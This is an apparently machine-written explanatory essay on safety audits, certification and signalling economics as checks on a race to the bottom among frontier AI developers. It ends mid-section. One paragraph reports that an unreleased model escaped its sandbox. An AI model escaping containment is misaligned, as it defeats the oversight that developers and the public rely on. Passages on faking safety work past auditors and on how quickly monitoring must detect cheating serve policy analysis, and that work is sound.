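# Safety certification and audits as a check on a race to the bottom in AI

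## Hidden safety work and the pressure to cut corners

A safety audit of an AI company systematically examines evidence to determine whether the company's safety claims are true or whether it meets a standard. Certification, which may follow an audit, is a certifier's formal statement that a product, a process or a whole company meets the standard. Both are routine for consumer goods and food, and investors expect auditors to check a company's accounts, but in AI both are new. Interest in them grew largely out of a worry about competition. Careful development takes time and money, and outsiders can rarely see whether a company has been careful, so a company that skimps may gain on its rivals without being penalized.

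The companies in question are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known.

### What care costs

Larkfield, an imaginary frontier developer, has just trained a new model and wants to sell it. Before release, its staff test whether the model will help users make weapons or break into computer networks, and whether it behaves as intended when it works unsupervised. They build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because a thief who copies them has the model. All of this takes engineers and computing power that Larkfield could have used to make its next model more capable.

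Other costs are harder to find in a budget. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts performance a company gives up (a speed limit on a self-driving car, for instance), revenue from products it declines to build, such as certain kinds of facial recognition, and the loss of a lead. A company that reaches the market first can sign up customers who later find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce hardware and researchers before its competitors do.

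Two decisions in 2026 give an idea of how long safety work can delay a model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model got out of its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The main reasons were to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

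Being first may matter less than this suggests. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and wait until it is clearer what customers want and what the law requires. Companies are less tempted to skimp on safety when speed brings little advantage, and the paper presents its analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

### Why published documents are not enough

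Larkfield will probably publish a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and known risks. If the card reports extensive testing and a low risk of misuse, a rival that ran half the tests could make the same claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or show whether its results hold in other settings. Readers also can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

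Fuller disclosure would close only part of the gap. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would be useful to anyone trying to make one, and developers have commercial secrets and users' private data to protect. Some of the risk also arises before a product is public. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that on many occasions "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for models that developers use internally. Customers could not discover this by using the version on sale.

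*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) borrows two terms from the management literature for qualities of this kind. Outsiders can judge a *credence attribute*, such as whether a system treats different groups of people fairly, only at great cost or after many observations. They cannot judge a *Potemkin attribute*, such as how much testing a system went through before release, without inside information. Much of the safety work Larkfield pays for is therefore impossible for customers to check. Customers could wait and count the accidents, which is tolerable for a product like a toaster, but Askell and colleagues point out that this is a bad way to learn about systems whose failures could be catastrophic or irreversible.

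Larkfield may not know the answer either. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and a developer can be sincerely overconfident about its own model. An auditor can reveal what a developer privately knows, but there is less to reveal when nobody can reliably measure the risk.

### Hidden quality and harm to outsiders

Two separate problems follow, and they need different remedies. The first is hidden quality. If Larkfield raises its prices to pay for safety work, buyers who cannot distinguish it from a cheaper, less careful rival have no reason to pay the difference. In 2026 Brundage and colleagues warned that frontier AI markets are prone to adverse selection, where poor sellers crowd out good ones, because less cautious developers can make similar claims at lower cost.

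The other is harm to outsiders, which economists call a negative externality. This problem would remain even if every buyer knew exactly how safe each model was. A bank that uses Larkfield's model to write software would pay for reliability, because errors would harm the bank. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Their AI example is software that estimates whether an accused person should stay in jail before trial. The authorities buy it, but the accused suffer if it is biased.

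In an extreme case, the damage could exceed what a company and its insurer could pay. Beyond that point, greater harm would not make the threat of a lawsuit any stronger. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its share sale, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those risks extend to far more people than the parties to any contract with Anthropic.

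A trustworthy certificate addresses the problem of hidden quality by letting buyers who want a careful supplier find one, but it gives nobody a reason to care about strangers. To protect strangers, a legislature has to set a minimum standard, a court has to award damages, or an insurer has to be responsible for paying them. Audits help all three by showing who has been careful, but the pressure on companies comes from the law or the money at stake. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces together have made failures expensive for the companies themselves.

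### The race in a table

Larkfield now has one rival, and each company chooses to be careful or fast. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. Larkfield's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Larkfield is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival is careful, Larkfield gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival is fast, Larkfield gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Larkfield does better by going fast either way, and the rival faces the same choice. So both go fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because rivals that cut it gain an advantage. Neither company has pulled ahead, and both now have riskier products.

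Askell and colleagues state the condition for escaping it in general terms. Let *p* be the probability, in Larkfield's estimate, that the rival will be careful. Write *a* for Larkfield's payoff when both are careful, *b* when Larkfield alone is careful, *c* when Larkfield alone is fast, and *d* when both are fast. Care is the better choice for Larkfield if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

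With the numbers in the table, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 1 + 3*p*. Going fast is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*, so even complete trust in the rival would not make Larkfield careful.

Suppose, though, that buyers can tell the two companies apart, and that a company that goes fast against a careful rival loses orders worth 2, even if the rival picks up none of them. The 4s in the table become 2s. Care is now worth 3*p* to Larkfield and speed 1 + *p*, so care pays more whenever *p* is above one half. Larkfield's best choice now depends on whether it trusts its rival to be careful, which gives it a reason to want proof. Visible safety work can therefore affect a race by changing what a company earns from cutting corners, and by changing what each company believes about the other.

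The table contains only the developers' payoffs and leaves out harm to outsiders, so two companies in the "careful" cell may still take less care than the public would want. It also leaves out that real companies choose how careful to be by degrees, which formal race models include, and that they meet repeatedly. Repeated meetings make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate. But rivals can retaliate only against cheating that they notice, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly.

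Amodei believes that competition can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always soon took more interest in the practice. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top", while granting that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". This is an executive's report on his own company, and the mechanism can work only for practices that job applicants know about. Other industry insiders are more pessimistic, telling Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

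### Standards, audits, certificates and licences

Several terms for outside checks are easy to confuse. A *standard* is a written set of requirements. One might require developers to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to store its weights where no single employee can copy them. An *evaluation* measures something about a model or the organisation that runs it. For example, testers might ask Larkfield's model several hundred biology questions and count the answers that an attacker could use.

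An *audit* of Larkfield goes further. The auditors read the test logs, interview staff and inspect the records of who had access to the weights, then decide whether Larkfield ran the tests it reported and whether it meets the standard. They may rely partly on evaluations, but a good test score alone would not show whether Larkfield tested the same model that it sells, or whether it ran the test ten times and published the best result.

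*Certification* is a certifier's formal statement that Larkfield meets the standard. Cihon and colleagues separate the assessor, who examines the company, from the certifier, who then makes the statement, though one body can do both jobs. If Larkfield issues the statement itself, this is self-certification, which has an evident conflict of interest. *Accreditation* is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent, and an accredited auditor can still find that Larkfield fails the standard.

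A *licence* is a government's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Larkfield can keep selling its model without a voluntary certificate, though customers may mind, but it must stop if it lacks a required licence. A government can combine the two by granting licences only to certified companies.

### From verifiable claims to the demand for auditors

By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published AI principles, but outsiders had little means of checking whether anyone followed them. That year Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. Their proposed remedies included opening more of AI development to oversight and strengthening incentives to meet safety standards.

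After a workshop in April 2019, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed a list of practical tools in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The tools were meant to support "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for others to test against evidence. One aim was to help a developer verify that its competitors were following best practice rather than cutting corners. Their first recommendation was a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits, in which an outside auditor sees confidential material and reports on whether the developer's claims hold. They compared the aim to air travel, where passengers rely on laws, institutions and technical checks more than on the manufacturer's publicity. They had not settled who should pay for the audits, and they doubted whether a single licence for auditors could cover such a varied field.

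Cihon and colleagues (2021) argued that certification gives companies credit for good practice and exposes those that fall short, provided that the certificate is accurate. If a company can get one without changing anything, it will. They therefore recommended repeated assessments by qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence, with serious consequences for failing. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, similarly concluded that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failure has real consequences.

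Outside evaluation of AI models developed slowly. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Even so, government institutes in Britain and the United States had found safety problems before release, and the developers had fixed them.

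In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies joined the demand for outside checks. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercially driven race to the bottom could make AI's risks more acute. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, advocated similar steps across the industry. In November, Amodei asked for legislation that would include testing and auditing, and on November 30 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

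The payoff table suggests why a developer might want such checks to apply to every company. Audits take money and staff time. If only the careful companies volunteer for them, as Brundage and colleagues warned in January 2026, the expense puts those companies at a further disadvantage, and the public remains exposed to risks from the companies that didn't volunteer.

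## When a certificate tells outsiders something

A careful developer gains from an audit only if the certificate changes what outsiders believe. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when this happens, mostly in the cases of used cars, job applicants and household goods. Their answers depend on who can get a certificate, what it costs them, and what outsiders conclude about companies without one.

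### Markets without certificates

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know whether a car is good and buyers do not. Good cars and bad ones ("lemons") therefore sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw theirs.

In Akerlof's numerical example, trade stops altogether. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of *p*/2 and are worth 0.75*p* on average to a buyer, who would have to pay *p*, so nobody buys at any price.

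AI has not gone this way, because customers can see that a model is useful. Akerlof also described a milder effect that fits AI better. When buyers judge sellers by the average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the sellers as a group, so each seller has little reason to supply it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI companies' spending on safety. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, but it suggests that even investors who want to reward careful companies may be unable to identify them.

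Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the ways markets cope with hidden quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains why these sometimes fail. Sellers offer warranties on cars and televisions but almost never on hospital care, because patients find it hard to judge the care even afterwards. Brands and personal experience help less when people buy rarely or can't trace a failure to its cause. An outside tester has more expertise than most buyers and can test once for all of them. In 1894 American fire insurers set up a bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety. Its reports gave makers of good devices a way to set themselves apart.

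### The separating condition

A certificate sets careful companies apart only if careless ones do not get it too. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the conditions for this using a model in which employers cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. Education in the model teaches applicants nothing useful, but it can still identify the able ones if getting it takes them less money, time or effort than it takes the others.

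Suppose a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and an able one 2. *y* units of education cost the less able worker *y* and the able worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everybody else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. Less able workers won't get that much education if *y\** is more than 1. Able workers will if *y\**/2 is less than 1, so if *y\** is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms that education is a good guide to ability.

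The reasoning carries over to a safety certificate. Let *B* be everything that the certificate brings its holder, such as extra sales or cheaper insurance. A careful developer will get certified if *B* is more than its cost of doing so. A careless developer will go without if *B* is less than its own cost. Only careful developers hold the certificate when

cost to a careful developer < *B* < cost to a careless developer.

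Larkfield already keeps good test logs and guards its weights, so an audit might cost it $5 million in fees and staff time. Its careless rival has weak security and no logs, and would have to spend $40 million to pass. If a certificate were worth $20 million, only Larkfield would apply, so outsiders could tell the two companies apart. If it were worth only $3 million, neither company would apply.

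Suppose governments start to buy only from certified developers, and the certificate becomes worth $60 million. The rival will then pay for one too. If it spends its $40 million on the missing safety work, it becomes a careful developer, and the certificate has improved safety even though buyers can no longer use it to tell the two companies apart. If the rival can instead spend the money on faking that work convincingly, buyers are worse off than before, because they now trust a company they used to doubt. A larger reward makes both options more attractive. Which one a careless company chooses depends on how hard it is to fool the auditors and what happens to companies that try.

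Spence's model also shows how a working signal can waste resources. If half the workers are able, an employer who cannot tell which ones pays everyone the average, 1.5. With education as a signal, able workers earn 2 but spend *y\**/2 on education, which leaves them with less than 1.5 for any threshold above 1. The less able earn 1, so everyone is worse off than without signalling. A higher threshold leaves able workers even worse off without improving the sorting. An audit that demanded twice as many documents could have the same effect. The comparison understates the value of safety certificates in one respect, because safety work can prevent harm, whereas the education in Spence's example produces nothing.

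A requirement can also last without conveying any information. If employers assume that anyone without a cheap qualification is less able, everyone will get it, and employers will learn nothing from it. They will also never see evidence against their assumption, because nobody applies without the qualification. An AI certificate that every developer could get for a small fee might last for years in the same way.

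### What errors do to a certificate

Auditors make mistakes, which the separating condition above does not account for. Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless developers apply for a certificate. Without certificates, an outsider who picks one of them at random has a 50% chance of picking a careful one. If the auditor passes 95 of the careful developers, the value of the certificate depends on how many careless ones also pass.

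| Careless developers that pass | Chance that a certified developer is careful | Chance that a rejected developer is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 95 ÷ 155, about 61% | 5 ÷ 45, about 11% |
| 10 of 100 | 95 ÷ 105, about 90% | 5 ÷ 95, about 5% |

With the lax audit, a certificate raises an outsider's confidence that a developer is careful by only about 11 percentage points, to 61%. Failing the audit is much more informative than passing it. If all 100 careful developers passed, the 61% would rise only to just under 63%, so nearly all the improvement has to come from catching more careless ones.

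The result also depends on how common careful developers are. If only one developer in five is careful, a certificate from the strict audit is right about 70% of the time. The same certificate therefore deserves less trust in a market full of careless sellers, where buyers need it most.

The discussion so far assumes that every developer applies, but applying costs money, and companies that are unlikely to pass may not try. Suppose a certificate is worth 10 to whoever receives it and an application costs 3, pass or fail. A careful developer with a 95% chance of passing has an expected value of 9.5 before the fee, so it applies. A careless developer facing the lax audit expects 6, so it applies too. Facing the strict audit, it expects only 1 and stays away. Every certified developer is then careful, even though the auditor would still have passed one careless applicant in ten. A strict audit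 therefore deters some careless developers from applying, as well as rejecting some who do. But it deters only companies that know they are careless, and a developer that overrates its own safety will still apply.

De and Nabar argued in 1991 that an error-prone certificate cannot separate sellers completely. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* replies that it can, once the model includes buyers' decisions about whether to buy. The practical difficulty for AI is that outsiders don't know the pass rates. There are few frontier developers, and a careless one that passes may go for years without a visible accident, so outsiders will be slow to learn from experience whether an audit is closer to the top or bottom row of the table.

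### Companies that stay silent

Outsiders may also learn something from a missing certificate. Viscusi (1978) pointed out in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* that sellers of above-average goods can pay for certification instead of leaving a market that pays them only the average price. The best sellers have the strongest reason to do so. Once they are certified, the average quality of the remaining uncertified goods falls, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to follow.

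The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom extended this reasoning in 1981 to any company that can prove its quality. If five developers' safety is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a buyer and all of them stay silent, buyers pay the average, 3. The developer worth 5 can do better by proving its quality. Buyers then know that the silent ones average 2.5, so the developer worth 4 comes forward. That lowers the average to 2, and the developer worth 3 follows, then the one worth 2. Only the worst stays silent, and buyers correctly infer its quality. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked perfectly, a government would not need to make disclosure compulsory, only to ensure that companies could prove their claims cheaply.

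Cost is the simplest obstacle. If proof costs each developer 1.2, the developers worth 5 and 4 still prove their quality. The developer worth 3 would keep 1.8 by doing so, against 2 by staying in the silent group, so it stays silent and buyers cannot tell it from the worst. For an AI company, disclosure has drawbacks beyond the auditor's fee. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a competitor that says little avoids this risk.

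The argument also assumes that everyone knows the company has the information. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) studies a market where some sellers have had their goods tested and others have not. Disclosure is then only partial, because a seller with bad results can pass for one that never ran the test. Companies may even prefer not to know. In its survey of the theory, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) mentions a 1985 model in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. An AI developer could skip a test for biological misuse for the same reason. The paper also mentions a company that withholds good news this year because, if it disclosed, it would have to explain its silence when next year's news was bad.

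Sellers also have to know which facts their audience will like. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses companies that stay quiet because they are unsure. A developer might hesitate to advertise how often its model refuses risky requests, for example, if some customers would see refusals as a fault. Competition can also discourage disclosure. In a model that the economist V. Joseph Hotz helped develop, even makers of good products may conceal their quality when disclosure is free, because better-informed buyers compare prices more closely and push prices down.

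This still assumes that people treat silence with enough suspicion. Jin and colleagues tested that assumption in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, senders should reveal every number except 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender says nothing.

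Senders revealed nearly all the highest numbers but often withheld middling ones. This worked in their favour, because receivers who heard nothing guessed too high. Receivers improved when they learned the true number immediately after each round, but much more slowly when feedback was delayed or aggregated. Buyers of AI systems are in a poor position to learn this way, since they may never find out what a silent developer was hiding. The players were inexperienced, and a government procurement office might be more suspicious, but selective disclosure also occurs outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues note that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until they had to, and that many universities publicized only the rankings in which they did well.

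### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A certificate can be profitable for the certifier without being informative. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, modeled a monopoly certifier that learns each seller's quality and then decides what to publish. In a range of settings, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard.

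Suppose the certifier gives all five developers the same certificate, and buyers assume that a developer without one must be the worst, worth 1. A certified developer could be any of the five, so buyers pay 3. The certificate therefore raises each developer's price by 2, and the certifier can charge nearly that much to all five, for a total of almost 10. If it published exact scores instead, the developer worth 2 would gain only 1 from certification and the worst would gain nothing, so no single fee would bring in more than 6. The certifier earns most from a certificate that gives buyers no information about the companies that hold it, and developers pay for it because buyers would otherwise assume they were the worst.

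Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal all their information. Even a monopoly certifier may reveal more when sellers choose the quality of their products. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that producers in that case would have no incentive to invest in quality unless some information reached buyers. In the model of *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, a monopoly certifier publishes a noisy signal rather than one that carries no information. The case where sellers choose quality is closer to AI, because developers choose how much safety work to do. Lizzeri's original result is still a warning about any scheme whose owner earns a fee per certificate and does not publish how many applicants fail.

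*Coarse Grades* makes a case for simpler marks over exact scores when participation is voluntary. A mediocre company has little reason to seek a score that will expose it as mediocre, but it may apply for a pass mark that it would share with better companies. If the pass mark is 3 in the earlier example with an application cost of 1.2, the certified developers average 4. The developer worth 3 then nets 2.8 by applying, compared with 1.5 if buyers group it with the two worst, so it applies. Buyers can no longer tell a 3 from a 5, but they can tell a 3 from a 1, which they could not do when exact scores kept the 3 from applying. Asseyer and Weksler reach a related conclusion, that a regulator who wants the market to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test than the most accurate one available.

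In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use. The EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives exact consumption and expected cost. A compulsory scheme can require exact figures because sellers cannot avoid a poor score by opting out.

Pass marks have a serious disadvantage for safety. A developer that has reached a pass mark of 3 gains nothing from improving to 5, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues worry that developers will therefore stop at minimum compliance. A few broad grades would be a compromise. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, but these grade how much confidence an audit justifies rather than how safe the company is.

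### When audits became optional

If choosing an audit is a signal, a law that makes everyone have one should destroy the signal. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, tested this by studying British private companies that had to have their accounts audited until a rule change made audits optional. In ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for accountants in Singapore, Lennox reports that 3,440 of the 5,139 small companies in the sample (67%) kept the audit in 2004, the first year of choice, and 1,699 (33%) dropped it.

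The study's design depends on the companies that kept the audit. Auditors examined their accounts in both 2003 and 2004, so lenders had no more checking to rely on than before. Lenders learned only that these companies wanted an audit when they could have avoided one. The companies' credit ratings improved, and the improvement remained after Lennox and Pittman controlled for changes in the economy and in the companies' size and performance. The companies that dropped the audit were downgraded, but their downgrades are harder to interpret because they lost the assurance of an audit at the same time as they revealed that they did not want one.

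In the last year that audits were compulsory, the companies that would later drop them also paid lower audit fees, averaging £4,270 compared with £5,680 for the others. The difference remained after controls for company size and other factors. Lennox infers that the first group had been buying as little auditing as the law allowed.

The study shows that professional readers of company accounts drew conclusions from the choice. It does not show that they were right, which would require tracking which companies failed to repay their debts. The rating agencies were also not neutral. *The impact of voluntary audit on credit ratings* (Dedman and Kausar, 2012) reports that agencies and accounting bodies had objected to Britain's audit exemptions and argued that the exemptions could lead to lower ratings. AI customers who do not assess companies for a living might pay less attention to which companies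 had volunteered.

Even if the result is right, it is only a modest argument against compulsory AI audits. Under a mandate, outsiders can no longer learn anything from a company's choice to be audited, but they can still learn from the findings. A mandate also produces findings about companies that would never have volunteered, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. Lennox's article gives the main economic argument for mandates, which is that companies left to themselves will buy too few audits because many people benefit from an audit without paying for it. The article adds that this argument is weak when hardly anyone outside the company benefits, which may be true of a small family firm but is not true of a frontier developer.

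The law could also require a basic audit of all developers and let them buy a stricter one. If outsiders could see which audit a developer had chosen, the choice would give them the kind of information that Lennox and Pittman detected. The British fee gap suggests that some companies buy stricter audits than others even under a mandate.

### Promises a company can withdraw

Developers have often tried to show that they are careful by making promises. A developer gives up almost nothing when it makes a promise, and a careless one can use the same words. By Spence's reasoning, a promise distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only if breaking it would seriously harm the developer, and would harm careless developers more, since they are more likely to want to break it.

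In the best-known case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, saying that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organizers of a November statement criticizing the company cited this decision.

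The reason is respectable, because in the payoff table for Larkfield and its rival, a company that is careful alone gets the worst result. But a company that had never intended to pause could have given the same reason, and outsiders could not tell which kind of company they were dealing with. This problem existed from the start, because the company made the promise for a close race, which is when it is hardest to keep. A company can withdraw teams and internal rules just as easily. Papakonstantinou and colleagues mention that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft its Ethics & Society division.

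An actual delay is better evidence than a promise to delay. When Anthropic postponed pretraining, it lost time it could not get back. But a company whose new model was late for other reasons could say it had delayed out of caution. An auditor with access to internal plans and records might be able to tell the difference.

An audit certificate mostly concerns work that a company has already done. Larkfield cannot undo the tests it ran last spring, and if it refuses next year's audit, its certificate will lapse and customers will notice. But the certificate does not oblige Larkfield to keep its safeguards afterwards. To hold the company to them, someone has to make dropping them expensive, through a law, a contract with damages or a deposit that the company would forfeit.

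The argument for a "race to the top" relies on less burdensome pressures. A leading developer adopts a safety practice and shows that it can still compete. Customers and recruits come to prefer that developer, and rivals copy the practice to win them back. Amodei gives the example of recruits who pressed other companies to match Anthropic. No company has to put itself at a disadvantage for long, because each expects the others to catch up.

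Critics accept that when customers notice a fault, such as unreliable answers, their complaints push the company to fix it, and a competitor's improvement adds to that pressure. They doubt that the same pressure extends to precautions customers cannot see. Independent audits would help by letting recruits and customers check whether a rival had really adopted such a precaution.

The critics also worry that safety practices spread too slowly. Anthropic's safety framework is a standard example of a practice that spread, but Meta didn't publish its own until 17 months later. The critics therefore want a legal minimum alongside the competition.

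## Whether visible safety slows a race

Visible safety work could make care worthwhile in Larkfield's payoff table, but much of that result comes from the assumptions built into a four-cell table. Researchers have built fuller models in which companies choose how fast to go, watch one another and react. In these models, visibility slows a race only under certain conditions. The effect depends largely on what becomes visible, how soon, and whether anything limits speed directly.

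### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest models of an AI race, contains a warning about transparency. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

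When *µ* is small, differences in capability are small too, so a team can overtake its rivals by skimping on safety, but it gains little by doing so when *µ* is large. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
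| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, a team that knows nothing about its position has no reason to give up any safety, because the extra chance of winning is not worth the extra chance of disaster. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to stay in contention. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. A leader ahead by 1 can take full precautions, but one ahead by 0.1 cuts its safety level to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster if it wins.

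The no-information case is the safest in every row. More information generally increases the risk, but the bottom row shows that when enmity and *µ* are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in the no-information case from zero to 60%.

The information in this model concerns capability, and teams choose their safety levels once, without seeing one another's. The result therefore doesn't show that safety audits are dangerous, but it does suggest that auditors should be careful about what else they publish. If a report revealed that Larkfield's unreleased model was almost as good as the market leader's, the leader might cut its own tests short. A report that Larkfield had finished its tests would give the leader no such reason. The safest case in the model, where teams don't know even their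 own capabilities, is out of reach anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams were effectively in this position because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but companies that now sell competing models have a much better idea of where they stand.

### How quickly cheating has to come to light

Armstrong's teams race only once, but companies that release one model after another can decide how careful to be based on what their rivals did last time. Suppose Larkfield and its rival agree to be careful, and each plans to stay careful until it sees the other cheat, then to go fast permanently. Let *R* be a company's payoff per period when both are careful, *P* its payoff when both are fast, and *T* its payoff when it cheats on a careful rival. A payoff one period from now is worth *d* times as much as the same payoff today, where the discount factor *d* is less than 1.

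A cheat that goes unseen for *k* periods earns *T* in each of them and *P* in every period afterwards. Staying careful is at least as good if

*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T*(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*) + *d*^*k* × *P*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to

*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right side is one half. If *d* is 0.9, then *d*^6 is about 0.53 and *d*^7 about 0.48. Restraint therefore holds if audits detect cheating within six periods and fails if they take seven, even though the companies and payoffs are the same.

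The longest delay at which restraint survives depends on the other numbers. It is ten periods when cheating is worth 4, as in the earlier table, and six when cheating is worth 5. A less patient company needs closer watching. If *d* falls to 0.8 and cheating is still worth 5, the limit drops to three periods. A company may be impatient if it is running out of money or expects the next model to settle the contest.

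If a period is a month, an annual audit on a fixed date is too slow, because a company can start cheating the day after the auditors leave. Surprise inspections work better. Suppose each month of cheating has a one-in-nine chance of being detected, so that cheating goes undetected for nine months on average. With the original numbers, companies still have just enough reason not to cheat, although a fixed delay of seven months would make cheating worthwhile. This is because a company discounts later months, so it loses more from being caught early than it gains from being caught late.

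The calculation assumes that audits never raise a false alarm about a careful company. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, cooperation would last about four years on average before one ended it. Companies could agree on a milder punishment than racing permanently, but it would deter less.

It also assumes that a race still hurts the cheater once it begins, but by then the cheater may be too far ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, analyzes this problem for two countries, one of which is ahead and pauses while the other may secretly continue. The leader needs time to detect the breach and more time to restart its own work. Unless the agreed pause ends sooner, these two delays together must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up.

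Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so catching up takes less and less time. If detection takes three months and restarting takes two, the leader can respond in five months, which is soon enough if the follower needs eight to close the gap. Once the follower's research runs twice as fast, it needs only four months, and the same inspection system is too slow. Gan concludes that a long agreement needs a response deadline that tightens over time, an earlier restart or additional safeguards.

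### Racing and pacing

A repeated game with fixed payoffs leaves out the danger that makes restraint desirable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include this danger in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

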